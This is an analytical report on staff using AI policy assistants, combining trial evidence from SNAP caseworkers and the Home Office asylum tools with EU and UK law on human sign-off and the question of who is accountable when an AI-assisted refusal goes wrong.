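Unaided staff also differ from one another in their decisions. In *The Effect of Means-Tested Transfers on Work*, Cook and East (2023) found that which caseworker an applicant happened to get affected whether they received benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US program formerly called food stamps. An assistant might reduce some of these differences, but it could also repeat one mistake across every caseworker's files.

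### What the assistant has to beat

Suppose a share *p* of the assistant's answers is wrong, and readers catch and correct a share *c* of those. If readers never reject a right answer, the error that remains is:

$$\text{remaining error} = p\,(1-c)$$

With 10% of answers wrong and readers catching 20% of those, 8% of answers remain wrong. That is a clear improvement for a team that gets 15% of questions wrong unaided, but it would increase errors for a team that gets only 5% wrong. If the Canada Revenue Agency's figure of 92% is right, its agents already get 8% of answers wrong, so this assistant could make them faster but not more accurate.

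The team with a 5% error rate would benefit only if its readers caught more than half of the wrong answers, or if the assistant got fewer than 6.25% wrong with readers still catching 20% of those. The second condition may be harder to meet than it sounds, because such a team probably knows the ordinary rules well and may use the assistant mainly for awkward cases, where the assistant is also more likely to be wrong. An employer therefore has to measure the team's error rate and the assistant's on the same questions.

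The formula also counts every error equally, so an assistant could reduce the total and still do harm if it replaced many small mistakes about forms with a few wrongful refusals.

### A trial with benefits caseworkers

The closest experiment to a policy assistant at work also concerns SNAP. For *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide the claims. Between May and July 2025, each took a test of 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules in California. The researchers made the questions hard by drawing the topics from errors that official reviewers find in SNAP cases. At least two experts on those reviews confirmed each correct answer.

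Gosciak and colleagues randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to a control group, which saw only the question and some facts about the client. The other 94 also saw a suggestion from a chatbot. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, had written the suggestions beforehand, and the researchers chose how many would be wrong. For some caseworkers the chatbot was right on 53% of the questions, and for others it was always right.

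| Accuracy of the chatbot | Number of caseworkers | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49.0% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76.3% |

Caseworkers answered more questions correctly with even a mediocre chatbot than with none, but they gained little once the chatbot's accuracy passed about 80%. With a nearly perfect chatbot, they still got almost a quarter of the questions wrong. Random guessing would have got 20% to 25% right.

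To see the effect of a single right or wrong suggestion, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions that at least some participants saw with a wrong suggestion. They sorted these questions by how well the control group did on them. The last column of the table below shows the share of suggestions that would have to be right for caseworkers to do as well as they did without any. That share is calculated from the other figures and doesn't appear in the paper.

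| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All (35) | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On hard questions, almost any chatbot would have helped, because caseworkers got so few right on their own. On easy questions, a chatbot would have had to be right more than about 81% of the time to help. This figure is rough because it is based on only four easy questions. It also assumes that people react to a suggestion in the same way regardless of the chatbot's overall quality. The trial supports this assumption, since caseworkers' agreement with the chatbot didn't vary significantly with its quality.

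An organisation that tests its assistant only on difficult questions could therefore overrate it. Staff also ask about things they half know, where a wrong answer can replace a right one. On the easy questions, three-quarters of the control group's answers were right, but with a wrong suggestion the figure fell to less than a third.

### Right answers that staff reject

The trial also gives an idea of how much the simple formula leaves out. Caseworkers who saw a right suggestion still got 27.1% of these questions wrong. If *r* is the share of right suggestions that end in a wrong answer, the full formula is:

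$$\text{remaining error} = p\,(1-c) + (1-p)\,r$$

Only 18.5% of answers were correct when the suggestion was wrong, close to the 20% in the example above. With that value for *c*, 27.1% for *r* and a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, the total error rate is about 33%. Errors after wrong suggestions make up 8 percentage points of this, and errors after right suggestions make up 24. The total is still far below the control group's 62% error rate on the same questions.

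Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a much larger problem than wrong suggestions, given how accurate chatbots may become. Their data supports this for hard questions. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, though they would have scored 100% by copying its answers.

But the caseworkers had no way of knowing how accurate their chatbot was. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation 0.04). If they had trusted it more, those with a poor chatbot would have repeated more of its mistakes. The 18.5% is also weak evidence that they caught errors, since it is slightly below what guessing would produce.

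Other experiments show a similar pattern. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better than the people, but outperformed both when the people were better. Results were also worse for decisions than for producing content. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and the average loss disappeared when the analysis covered only the later ones.

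Using data from an earlier chatbot experiment, Recchia and colleagues found that people could have achieved some of their gains simply by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy would also have worked well for the SNAP caseworkers, but they often gave up correct answers on easy questions and resisted correct suggestions on hard ones. The strategy depends on people recognizing what they don't know, which is difficult when a rule has an exception they have never come across.

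### How far the trial applies to a policy assistant

The control group's 49% probably makes the chatbot look more helpful than it would be at work. Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use Google or other tools, whereas a caseworker with a difficult client could open the policy manual or ask a colleague. The trial therefore compares using a chatbot with relying on memory, but an employer needs to know how the chatbot compares with using the manual.

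Other features of the study made it harder for the caseworkers to catch mistakes. The suggestions had no citations, so caseworkers had no cited source to check. The researchers and SNAP experts also chose the most plausible wrong suggestions they had, and an assistant's ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot. About 37% of participants failed a difficult attention test halfway through, although they weren't significantly less accurate than the rest. Staff handling a real claim have more reason to concentrate.

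The multiple-choice format also matters. The trial was inspired by a chatbot from Nava, a US company that builds public services and employs one of the researchers. Nava's chatbot got 85% of the study's questions right in multiple-choice form. The researchers also gave it 89 of them as open questions, the way a caseworker would ask them. On those 89, it scored 85% in multiple-choice form and 76% in open form.

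Suggestions saved almost no time. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without, not counting the time spent typing and rephrasing a question. A tool that did shorten calls could help applicants even if it made staff no more accurate. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) examines SNAP call centres in Missouri that were so congested that nearly half of all denials were procedural, because applicants couldn't complete a required interview.

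Nava also tried its chatbot in real work. The chatbot retrieves text from vetted sources and cites them, so it is much closer to a policy assistant than the suggestions in the trial. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, and they sent 14 prompts each on average, or one a week. Use declined over time. There were signs that the chatbot made the work less of a strain, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

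Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40% in relative terms. This roughly matches the trial's increase from 49% to 70%, so it doesn't show that caseworkers in the pilot gave clients better advice. Chen and colleagues also write that newer staff benefit most, but the trial provides little support for this because years of experience were only weakly related to how well caseworkers did. Even a large gain per question would change little in the overall work of a caseworker who asks one question a week.

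### Which advice officials follow

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. It could explain why some caseworkers gave up their own right answers on easy questions, but not why some rejected the assistant's right answers on hard ones.

Officials may instead follow advice that matches their own view. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found that police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that agreed with their intuitive professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. Selten and colleagues see some good in this, because officers can use their discretion to correct a faulty recommendation. But a sound recommendation may also fail to correct an officer's prejudice.

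People can be selective in the same way with advice from a human expert. For example, they may accept an unfavourable prediction more readily when it concerns someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. If officers treat a policy assistant's answers like this, they would be less likely to catch a wrong "no" for some claimants than for others, and an average catch rate would not show the difference.

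*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which child welfare workers knew the limits of their risk-scoring tools and overrode erroneous recommendations. Those workers had met the families, or at least knew the case, so they had information the tool lacked. An officer who relies on a policy assistant to learn what the rule is usually has no such information.

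In their own tests, Moon and colleagues used language models to track progress in case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help workers notice gaps in routine work but missed cases that called for judgment based on social work training, where the workers would have wanted help. A policy assistant may likewise be most useful for the questions that staff find easiest to answer from the manual.

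Citations or further research may not make people better at catching errors. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could then check them online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. After their research, they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) has more encouraging results. Participants rated the accuracy of a chatbot's statements about data, and some could follow citations to the analysis steps behind each statement. Compared with no explanation, citations lowered the ratings of incorrect statements and tended to raise those of correct ones, which helped participants tell the two apart.

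The likely reason is that anyone who follows the link may be able to see a faulty step in an analysis, but not a missing exception. Citations should therefore increase *c* mainly for misquoted or invented rules.

### Asylum Policy Search at the Home Office

The UK Home Office has tested a policy assistant, Asylum Policy Search (APS), with officials who decide real cases. APS is a chat tool that finds and summarises the department's country policy information on matters such as conditions in an applicant's country of origin. Finding this information takes a long time, particularly for new decision-makers.

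The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a pilot from October to December 2024. Fifty decision-makers used the tool and logged 270 cases, while 30 others worked without it and logged 214.

Staff with the tool spent on average 37 fewer minutes per case researching country information, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Users reported that the tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. Of the 39 people who answered a survey afterwards, 79% were confident that its answers accurately represented the country notes, and 5%, or about two people, were not. Only 54% said they would continue to use it, although interviewees liked being able to find relevant information quickly. Three-quarters thought further development, such as adding more sources, could make it more useful.

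The Home Office had a sample of decisions from both groups reviewed under its usual quality procedure. The reviewers upheld a similar proportion in each group, and outcomes were also similar across nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum. The evaluation concludes that the tool did not appear to affect the quality of decisions.

The pilot provides better evidence than most employers have for their assistants, because it includes a comparison group and a review of finished decisions. Saving 37 minutes per case with no visible loss of quality would benefit both the department and people waiting for a decision. But the pilot leaves many questions unanswered.

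The time saving is based on decision-makers' own logs. They knew whether they had the new tool and that it was supposed to save time, which could have influenced their estimates. People with the tool also logged fewer cases, about 5.4 each compared with 7.1 for those without it, so the logs don't show that users completed more cases. The lower number doesn't necessarily mean that the tool slowed anyone down, since people may have logged only some of their work or had harder cases.

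The Home Office chose the two participating units because they were available, and it doesn't report assigning people to the groups at random. Both groups had a similar mix of nationalities and asylum claims, so the case mix doesn't explain the time saving. But the groups could have differed in experience, and a new decision-maker may take far longer than a veteran to find the right country note. Other units could see a larger or smaller benefit.

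The finding on quality is the hardest to interpret, because the evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions reviewed or the percentages upheld. If reviewers checked 50 decisions from each group and the tool doubled the rate of faulty decisions from 10% to 20%, a standard statistical test would miss the increase about 70% of the time. Even a review of all 484 logged cases would miss an increase from 10% to 15% about 60% of the time. "No difference seen" is therefore compatible with a tool that improves or worsens decisions by several percentage points.

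The evaluation has no measured error rate for the tool's answers either. The 79% describes users' confidence, and the SNAP caseworkers' confidence in their chatbot was almost unrelated to its accuracy. The evaluation's 9% figure for inaccurate or incomplete summaries is for a separate tool that summarises asylum interviews. Both *p* and *c* in the formula are unknown for APS.

The Home Office does not let decision-makers use the tool by itself to decide a claim. They have to open the full country note or information response that it draws on. The department also limited what the tool can do, to avoid overreliance. Having to open the full note is a stronger safeguard than a link, but it wouldn't reveal a relevant note that the search had missed.

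If some people in the pilot broke the rule and read only the summary, part of the 37-minute saving came from skipping the check. The evaluation doesn't report how often decision-makers opened the notes or how long they spent on them. Its evidence that they didn't rely too heavily on the tool comes from interviews with ten users, and people who over-rely on a tool may not realise it.

The evaluation recommended continuous monitoring and a larger study of any wider rollout. In a written answer to Parliament in November 2025, Norris, a Home Office minister, confirmed that all asylum decision-makers had access to APS (*Asylum*, 2025). In a further answer in April 2026, Norris described the tool as fully rolled out and acknowledged that there was no standard operating procedure for its use (*Asylum*, 2026).

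The department has other safeguards. According to the April answer, caseworkers had comprehensive training on APS before it went into operation, and all staff had to complete a general course on AI in 2025. Subject experts continue to test the tool with the team responsible for country policy. Decision-makers can report problems to a dedicated inbox, but they can only report the problems they notice. Expert testing could provide the missing value of *p* if the Home Office published the results. To estimate *c*, the Home Office would also have to find out what decision-makers do with a wrong answer. Without a standard procedure, they may have different ideas of how much of the country note they need to read.

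## What do European and British law require when a human signs off?

An asylum official can sign a decision after studying the full country note or after only skimming the search tool's summary. Under European and British law, her signature does less to show that legal requirements were met than an employer might expect.

### A score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

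The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it less certain that an employer can avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign every refusal in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her its data on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the details secret and argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

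The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA had also profiled OQ by automatically using her personal data to evaluate or predict something about her. The score affected her significantly because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Human involvement at the bank therefore made no difference, because the automated decision had come earlier.

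The court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the logic behind it to OQ, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't have that information.

The ruling depends heavily on how lenders used the scores. The court relied on the German court's description of that use to conclude that the score was a decision, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law. A score that lenders often overruled might not have counted as a decision.

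### Does the judgment reach a cited answer?

The CJEU ruled on credit scores, so its reasoning extends to policy assistants only by analogy. The analogy is weak when an assistant merely states that staff need 12 months' service for paid parental leave. The court linked Article 22 to the evaluation of personal aspects such as health, reliability or performance at work, and stating a general leave rule involves no such evaluation.

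The gap in protection is also smaller because the same employer runs the assistant, keeps the manual and refuses the leave. The employee can ask that employer for an explanation. The employer may not know why the assistant found section 4.2 and missed the circular, but it can at least look up both documents.

On the other hand, officers often ask about a particular employee, and "yes, 15 months" is a conclusion about that person. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", so it could also cover processing that isn't profiling. If officers adopt the assistant's "no" in almost all cases, that answer plays much the same role as SCHUFA's score.

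It's still unclear whether adding up months of service would be enough to bring an answer under Article 22. SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, so the court didn't have to decide how the article treats simpler calculations. The article probably doesn't cover a general statement of a rule. It is much more likely to cover a refusal that the assistant suggests for a named employee and that officers routinely adopt.

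An employer would need evidence of how often its officers follow its assistant's answers. The Los Angeles benefits caseworkers often rejected correct suggestions, so they fell well short of following the chatbot in almost all cases. But they were taking a test, and officers with a queue of real applications may behave differently.

If Article 22 applied, the employer would need one of the three legal grounds and would have to give the employee "meaningful information about the logic involved". Parts of the GDPR may change. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, has agreed its position on simplifying EU data protection rules.

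### The AI Act starts from the intended purpose

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists eight areas in which a system may be high-risk, including employment, essential public services and benefits, and migration and asylum. Only certain uses within each area qualify, such as evaluating whether someone is eligible for public assistance benefits. In employment, these uses include decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, which could cover a refusal of parental leave.

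US agencies have to ask whether an AI output actually supplies the justification for a decision. Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement cannot change this purpose. A provider therefore can't take a system out of the high-risk category just by requiring someone to approve its output.

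Article 6(3) does exempt some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, provided they don't profile people. The provider has to show that the system is intended to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files into fixed categories or finding duplicates
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a human properly reviews it
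- perform a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching documents before the assessment

One of the European Commission's examples closely resembles a policy assistant. In it, a system gives a public benefits official references to the relevant legal provisions and possibly to internal guidelines. The Commission thinks this could count as preparatory, because the system supplies general information and doesn't evaluate the case. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case doesn't qualify.

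If refusing parental leave is a high-risk use, the draft suggests these results for the fictional assistant:

| Intended output | Exempt as preparatory? |
|---|---|
| Links to sections 4.2 and 4.7 and the circular | Probably |
| "Staff need 12 months' service" | Probably, as general information, even though it is wrong for some births |
| "This employee doesn't qualify" | No |
| A "no" that makes the leave system close the application | No, because the provider has to assess the combined system |

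The same chat window can produce all four. To rely on the exemption, a provider would have to restrict the assistant to general information and describe that limit consistently. The European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. An employer that changes the purpose of a general chatbot so that it becomes high-risk can become subject to the provider's duties.

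As in the US, a classification made at launch can miss gradual changes in how staff use a tool. The provider assesses the system beforehand, and the Act treats misuse as outside the intended purpose. So the provider's classification could remain correct even if officers start pasting a rule-finding assistant's answers into refusals. The provider's position would be weaker if this use was foreseeable and its own materials didn't clearly exclude it.

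Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Awareness may not help much by itself, since the people who researched GPT-4's long answers online knew that it made mistakes and still became more confident in those answers.

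### When the AI Act's duties start

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the new dates apply even if the technical standards are late.

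Harmonised standards are meant to give providers a recognised way to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one had appeared, on quality management. Providers therefore have none for human oversight yet.

A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't obvious whether replacing the language model behind a policy assistant would count as a significant design change. According to the European Commission, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

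The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft on 12 November 2026. It also notes that since February 2025 employers have had to ensure that staff who use AI adequately understand how it works and what risks it brings, whether or not the system is high-risk.

### What the UK means by meaningful involvement

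The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced Articles 22A to 22D, which apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

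The new rules are also more permissive. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, as quoted by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health information, which staff could easily reveal to an assistant when asking about sick leave.

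The ICO set out its reading of the new test in draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and Hogan Lovells, a law firm, expected the final version that summer. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
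- have suitable training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based

The person has to do this for every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement.

This limits how much time an employer can save by checking only some answers. Refusing parental leave is probably a significant decision, because it affects someone's pay and employment. If an officer adopts the assistant's "no" without looking at the rules or the employee's record, her approval would be hard to defend as meaningful.

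In one ICO example of human involvement that meets its criteria, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly been late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The manager can see everything she needs. But an officer who reviews section 4.2 and the employee's dates could meet the same criteria and still miss the circular, much as she could under OPM's test.

An employer might also argue that its assistant makes no decision, because the ICO excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. But a policy assistant also selects which rule in the staff manual to apply and sometimes interprets it, so this argument works only for the simplest questions.

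Organisations seem to apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently, according to evidence the ICO (2026) refers to in a draft impact assessment for its guidance.

### The dispute over the asylum tools

Besides Asylum Policy Search (APS), the Home Office uses Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS), which summarises applicants' interviews. Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that APS was fully in use by July 2025 and ACS followed in April 2026. Alsherif works for the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation campaigning for the government to suspend both tools.

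In March 2026 the group published an 84-page legal opinion that it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They concluded that aspects of the Home Office's use of the tools were likely to be unlawful. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, from a British immigration law website, summarises their grounds:

- **Procedural fairness.** Applicants don't learn that officials use AI in their cases and don't see the text it produces, so they can't correct mistakes.
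- **Relevant evidence.** Officials who rely on summaries may overlook evidence they have to consider, or base a decision on a factual error.
- **Duty of inquiry.** A public body has to take reasonable steps to inform itself. The barristers argue that this includes investigating the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias and alternatives without AI.
- **Data protection.** Interview summaries contain sensitive information about matters such as religion, political beliefs and sexual orientation.
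- **Equality.** Without a published equality impact assessment, the Home Office can't show that it has considered discriminatory effects.

The Home Office says the tools don't decide claims. If officials open the full country note, as the Home Office's rules for APS require, and then reach their own view, the decision probably has meaningful human involvement under the UK GDPR. That answers only part of the opinion, because fairness, the duty of inquiry and the duty to consider relevant evidence all apply when a human decides.

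The facts are also disputed. According to Alsherif and Deen, caseworkers don't have to check the tools' output against the original material. This is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's rule about opening country notes, unless the rule covers only APS or officials don't treat it as binding. APS has no standard operating procedure, so outsiders can't easily find out.

The arguments are stronger for ACS than for APS. An applicant knows what she said in her interview and can spot a wrong summary. The barristers also consider the case for telling applicants strongest for ACS. APS summarises information about countries, most of which isn't personal data, though an applicant might still know that a summary of conditions in her home region is out of date. On the duty of inquiry, the Home Office can point to its pilot, although the evaluation didn't measure how often APS answers were wrong.

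The opinion is legal advice to a campaign group and is not binding. It could support challenges by individual applicants, but Alsherif and Deen's June 2026 briefing mentions no court ruling on either tool. It is therefore uncertain whether judges would accept the opinion's account of what fairness requires.

The AI Act doesn't apply to the Home Office's tools, but EU authorities using similar ones might face fewer duties than the barristers derive from English law. A tool that produces neutral interview summaries can be exempt because its work is preparatory, according to the examples on the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page. It loses the exemption if it adds material, assesses credibility or links the applicant's statements to the legal framework. A tool that only summarises general country information probably has a stronger claim to the exemption.

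### What a signature would prove

The rules differ in what they expect of the person who signs:

| Rules | What the person has to do | What the signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 after SCHUFA | Use enough judgment that the output doesn't determine the result in almost all cases | That a human acted last, which was also true of OQ's lender on SCHUFA's account |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Oversee the system with the ability to question and override it | Nothing about whether she could do so effectively |
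| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Review the relevant data before the decision takes effect, with authority to change it | When she approved it, and perhaps that she had the authority |
| British public law, for public bodies | Consider the relevant evidence and follow a fair procedure | Who took responsibility, but not what she read |

The ICO recommends recording how the human was involved, not only that someone approved the result. For parental leave, the record could list the provisions the officer read, the dates she applied them to and any point on which she disagreed with the assistant. An officer can fill in the record without doing the work, but a false or empty record is easier to detect than a signature given without checking. If the record lists section 4.2 but not the date of birth, a reviewer can see that she didn't consider the circular.

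The pattern across many decisions may be more revealing. Suppose tests show that 5% of an assistant's suggested refusals are wrong, and officers have approved all 400 that it suggested. About 20 people would then have been wrongly refused. That would be strong evidence that the review was not meaningful, unless a careful reader of the cited section would also have missed the errors.

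## Who answers for an error, and can it be traced?

Suppose the HR officer accepts the assistant's answer, which cites only section 4.2, and signs a refusal of leave for the employee with 7 months' service and a child born in May 2026. The employer still owes the employee the leave, whoever made the mistake. Inside the organisation, the officer is the obvious person to blame because they signed the refusal, but at least four other people could have prevented it.

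| Person | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who signed | That circulars sometimes amend the manual | Her own check: she could have searched for amendments or asked the policy team |
| Her manager | How long a full check takes | The targets |
| Owner of the manual | That the circular lowers the threshold in section 4.2 | The text of section 4.2 |
| Team that runs the assistant | Whether the assistant finds the circular when someone asks about a birth in May | The document set and the search settings |
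| Supplier | That its product tends to miss amendments in separate files | The product, and the warnings it gives to customers |

The manual's owner probably had the easiest fix, which was to add a sentence to section 4.2 pointing to the circular. That sentence would have reached both the search software and the officer. The team that runs the assistant could have found the error with a single test question, but only if someone had told them about the circular.

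Managers can also contribute to errors by setting targets that leave staff too little time to check answers. In the earlier example, 20 questions a day take 140 minutes with full checks. If a manager's targets leave only an hour for those questions, staff can't fully check most of the answers, even if the written instructions require it.

The supplier has never seen the circular and couldn't have known about this mistake. But it may know from other customers that amendments are a weak point, and an employer can ask about that before signing the contract.

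### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes what happens when only someone like the officer is blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, although she had limited control over the system. This protects the system and the people who designed and managed it.

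One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the core, and newspapers blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open and let the cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their actions in isolation from the conditions others created.

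The HR officer was in a similar position, because she could see only section 4.2, which pointed to a refusal. But she had more control than the operators, who had to interpret several alarms at once while the reactor overheated. She could have put the file aside and asked the policy team, so how well the concept fits her depends on how much time her manager gave her. Elish's case studies also can't show how common misplaced blame is, because Elish chose them to illustrate it.

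In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, of which 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies then do harm, because they give agencies a false sense of security about adopting algorithms and make vendors and policymakers less accountable.

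Green cites evidence that people err both by trusting algorithms too much and by wrongly overriding them. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention rates. There are exceptions, such as child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their risk-scoring tool's errors.

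Much of this evidence concerns predictions and matches that people could not easily verify, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime. A leave threshold is written down somewhere, so an HR officer should be better at catching errors than Green's evidence suggests, at least when she knows where to look. His point about accountability applies more directly to her employer. Once someone has signed off on a decision and can be blamed for it, the employer has less reason to ask why the assistant didn't find the circular.

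### The duty to verify

On the opposing view, none of this changes much, because officials have always had to check what they put their names to, whether it came from a colleague, a newspaper or a search engine. The duty is easy to understand, and employers and regulators can enforce it without new laws. It also gives a specific person a reason to check, since fewer officers would consult the manual if they could excuse a wrong refusal by pointing to the assistant.

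Rachel Watson, who heads the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, applied this duty to a police report that contained AI-generated errors. According to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, she said the people who prepared and delivered the report had to make sure it was accurate and make reasonable efforts to get it right.

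How much an officer must verify depends on what "reasonable efforts" means. One error in that report was a football match that never took place, which anyone could have discovered in a minute. But an officer who doesn't know that a circular exists can't easily tell when to stop looking for it. The duty to verify therefore works well for invented sources and misquoted rules, but for missing exceptions it is fair only if the employer tells officers where amendments appear and gives them time to look. An officer who never opened section 4.2 has a weak defence, but one who read it carefully and checked the list of circulars has a good one, especially if the list was out of date.

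### Two public cases with invented sources

Maccabi Tel Aviv were due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city's Safety Advisory Group decided to exclude Maccabi's fans, largely on the advice of West Midlands Police. For a further meeting on 24 October, the force wrote a report that mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023. That match never took place, and the reference to it came from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

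*Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists this among eight inaccuracies in the report. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the case for the Home Secretary. He found that the force had overstated the part Maccabi fans played in disorder in Amsterdam the year before, and attributed this partly to confirmation bias.

It is uncertain how much Copilot contributed to the ban. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, presents the false information as the cause. But the group had decided on the ban eight days before the invented match appeared in the report. On the other hand, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, found that a police letter of 10 October already contained questionable claims, some from an AI search.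 Cooke found that the briefing on 16 October didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but he thought they would have been in the commanders' minds. The AI text seems to have reinforced a view the force already held.

The consequences reached several levels of the force:

- **The chief constable.** Craig Guildford retired in January 2026 and, as Wood (2026), in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*, reports, left with almost £60,000. The IOPC is investigating whether he failed to ensure due diligence over the report.
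- **The officer who led the work on the report.** This officer allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate.
- **The member of staff who ran the searches.** This person allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing afterwards to keep it out of the briefings.
- **Two other senior officers.** They face investigation for possible misconduct, one over the planning of the operation and the other over the report.

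For the first three, the IOPC (2026) sees an indication of possible gross misconduct. It announced this in August and stressed that its notices don't necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings. According to the OECD page, the force also suspended Copilot. The MPs also criticised the Safety Advisory Group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards.

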